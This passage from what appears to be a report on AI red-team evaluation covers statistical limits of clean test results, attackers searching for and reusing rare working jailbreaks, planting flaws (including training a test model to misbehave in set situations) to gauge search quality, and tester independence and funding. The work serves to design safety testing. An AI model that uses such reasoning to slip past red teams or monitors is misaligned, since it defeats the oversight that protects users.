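After 300 clean attempts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. At 1%, a million such requests would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. Lowering this upper limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean attempts.

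Medical researchers often use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a certain side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a red team's graders overlook half of all dangerous answers, 300 apparently clean attempts allow a true rate of up to about 2%, not 1%.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The team has then made only ten independent attempts, and the true share of ideas that work could be as high as 26%.

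Attackers also break the assumption that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works. A red team that tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it and share it with others. The attacker's success rate from then on is close to 100%, although the red team's result was correct for attacks picked at random. This may partly explain why most of the 12 published defences mentioned earlier failed when other researchers attacked them.

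A clean result can also go out of date, because it applies only to the model version tested, with the tools it had and the filter that was running. Thousands of clean attempts on Anthropic's public products would have revealed nothing about its contractor platforms, where the filters were off.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it cannot. Ten times as many attempts of the same kind would lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, but would not test an untried kind of attack.

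### Planting flaws

A red team that finds nothing may have tested a safe system or searched badly. One way to tell these apart is to plant flaws and count how many the team finds. Anthropic got a version of this check by accident when its large transcript search found all four incidents it already knew about.

Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in a test copy of a system. The red team finds 12 of them, or 60%, along with 30 flaws that nobody planted. If it also found 60% of the unplanted flaws, their total number is

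30 / 0.6 = 50

About 20 unplanted flaws therefore remain. This method comes from software engineering, and *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate its margin of error. With only 20 planted flaws, the margin is wide. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of unplanted flaws between about 37 and 83.

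The estimate also depends on these assumptions:

- The planted flaws are as hard to find as the others.
- The testers cannot tell which flaws are planted.
- Finding one flaw does not lead the testers to others.
- The team recognises a real flaw when it sees one and counts it only once.

The first assumption, that the team is as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, is the hardest to meet. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* states it explicitly. If the team is only half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, there are 100 real flaws and 70 remain. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* notes that real projects are likely to violate some assumptions of such estimates, and that few studies have compared the estimates with the actual number of remaining defects.

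A separate group should plant the flaws, because the builders would probably choose kinds they had already thought of. The group could, for example, switch off one of the test copy's filters on a single platform, or train the copy to misbehave in certain situations. It must keep a list of the flaws and make sure that none reaches the public version.

Planted flaws are more useful for judging how well a team searched than for estimating how many flaws remain. If a team finds only 4 of 20 planted flaws, it either searched badly or lacked the time or access to search well, so its failure to find real flaws shouldn't reassure anyone. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work where possible, since people may search harder when they know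 someone is testing them.

### Testers inside and outside the company

A company's own red team knows the system and can start work early, but its members work for the same employer as the builders and often share their assumptions. Outside testers avoid some of these problems but are often not fully independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block negative results.

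Assessors can remain dependent on a company after the contract is signed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model, so they may feel pressure to soften their findings. Researchers without a contract who probe models also risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

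In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. This should help testers find flaws that can't be seen from outside, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been disputes over publishing findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that restrictive terms can stop evaluators from following up unexpected findings, and recommends a procedure for requesting more access during the work.

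Some tests work better without special access. Brundage and colleagues note that a company's monitoring of suspicious accounts is hard to test if the company treats the testers' accounts differently. A red team should therefore do part of its work through ordinary accounts that the monitoring staff cannot recognise as the team's, with legal protection agreed in advance.

Researchers disagree about how to pay for this. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay into a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. They compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger but don't recommend a specific model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund, but only in combination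 with repeated measurements and higher pay.

### A possible design

The following design combines the fund with Gujarat's random assignment and repeated checks. Nobody has tested the whole of it on an AI company.

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An administrator independent of AI companies and testers | Draws at random from teams qualified for the task |
| Who pays | AI companies, through a common fund | Fixed fees in advance, with a bonus for accuracy |
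| What to test | The red team | Builders supply information but cannot limit the search |
| When to stop | The red team and the administrator | They set the rule in writing before the first test |
| Who sees the results | The builders, the company's board and the administrator | All receive the full report at the same time; the public gets a summary |
| Whether to delay release | A board committee whose pay does not depend on the launch | Release waits automatically if the model misses the agreed standard |

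The bonus should depend on finding planted flaws and on the results of repeated tests, because paying for each flaw would give testers a reason to report trivial ones. A second team, also chosen by the administrator, should repeat a random fifth of the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for such retests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

The stopping rule should cover the quality of the search as well as the number of attempts. Without such a rule, a company could stop after the first week in which the team finds nothing. The rule might require the team to make 3,000 attempts across several kinds of attack and find at least 16 of 20 planted flaws. If the team finds 17 planted flaws and no serious real ones, the committee has some reason to be reassured. If it finds no serious real flaws but only eight planted ones, the result is inconclusive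 and another team takes over.

The company should be able to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details from the public summary, but not change the conclusions. The committee could overrule an automatic delay only by publishing its reasons. It would still be part of the company, so its members might give in to the same pressure as everyone else, but the public would know that they had overruled the delay.

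Companies have little legal obligation to accept such terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits for catastrophic risks. California has set up a system for recognising independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Until the law requires more, a company could put money for testing into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did with an initial $130 million for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. The company could still decline to refill the trust.

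Companies could reserve the full procedure for models with new abilities or new safeguards. To find out whether it is worth the effort, several companies could randomly assign half of their major releases to the full procedure and half to their usual red teams, with the same number of planted flaws in each. They could then compare how many flaws the teams found and how long the work took.
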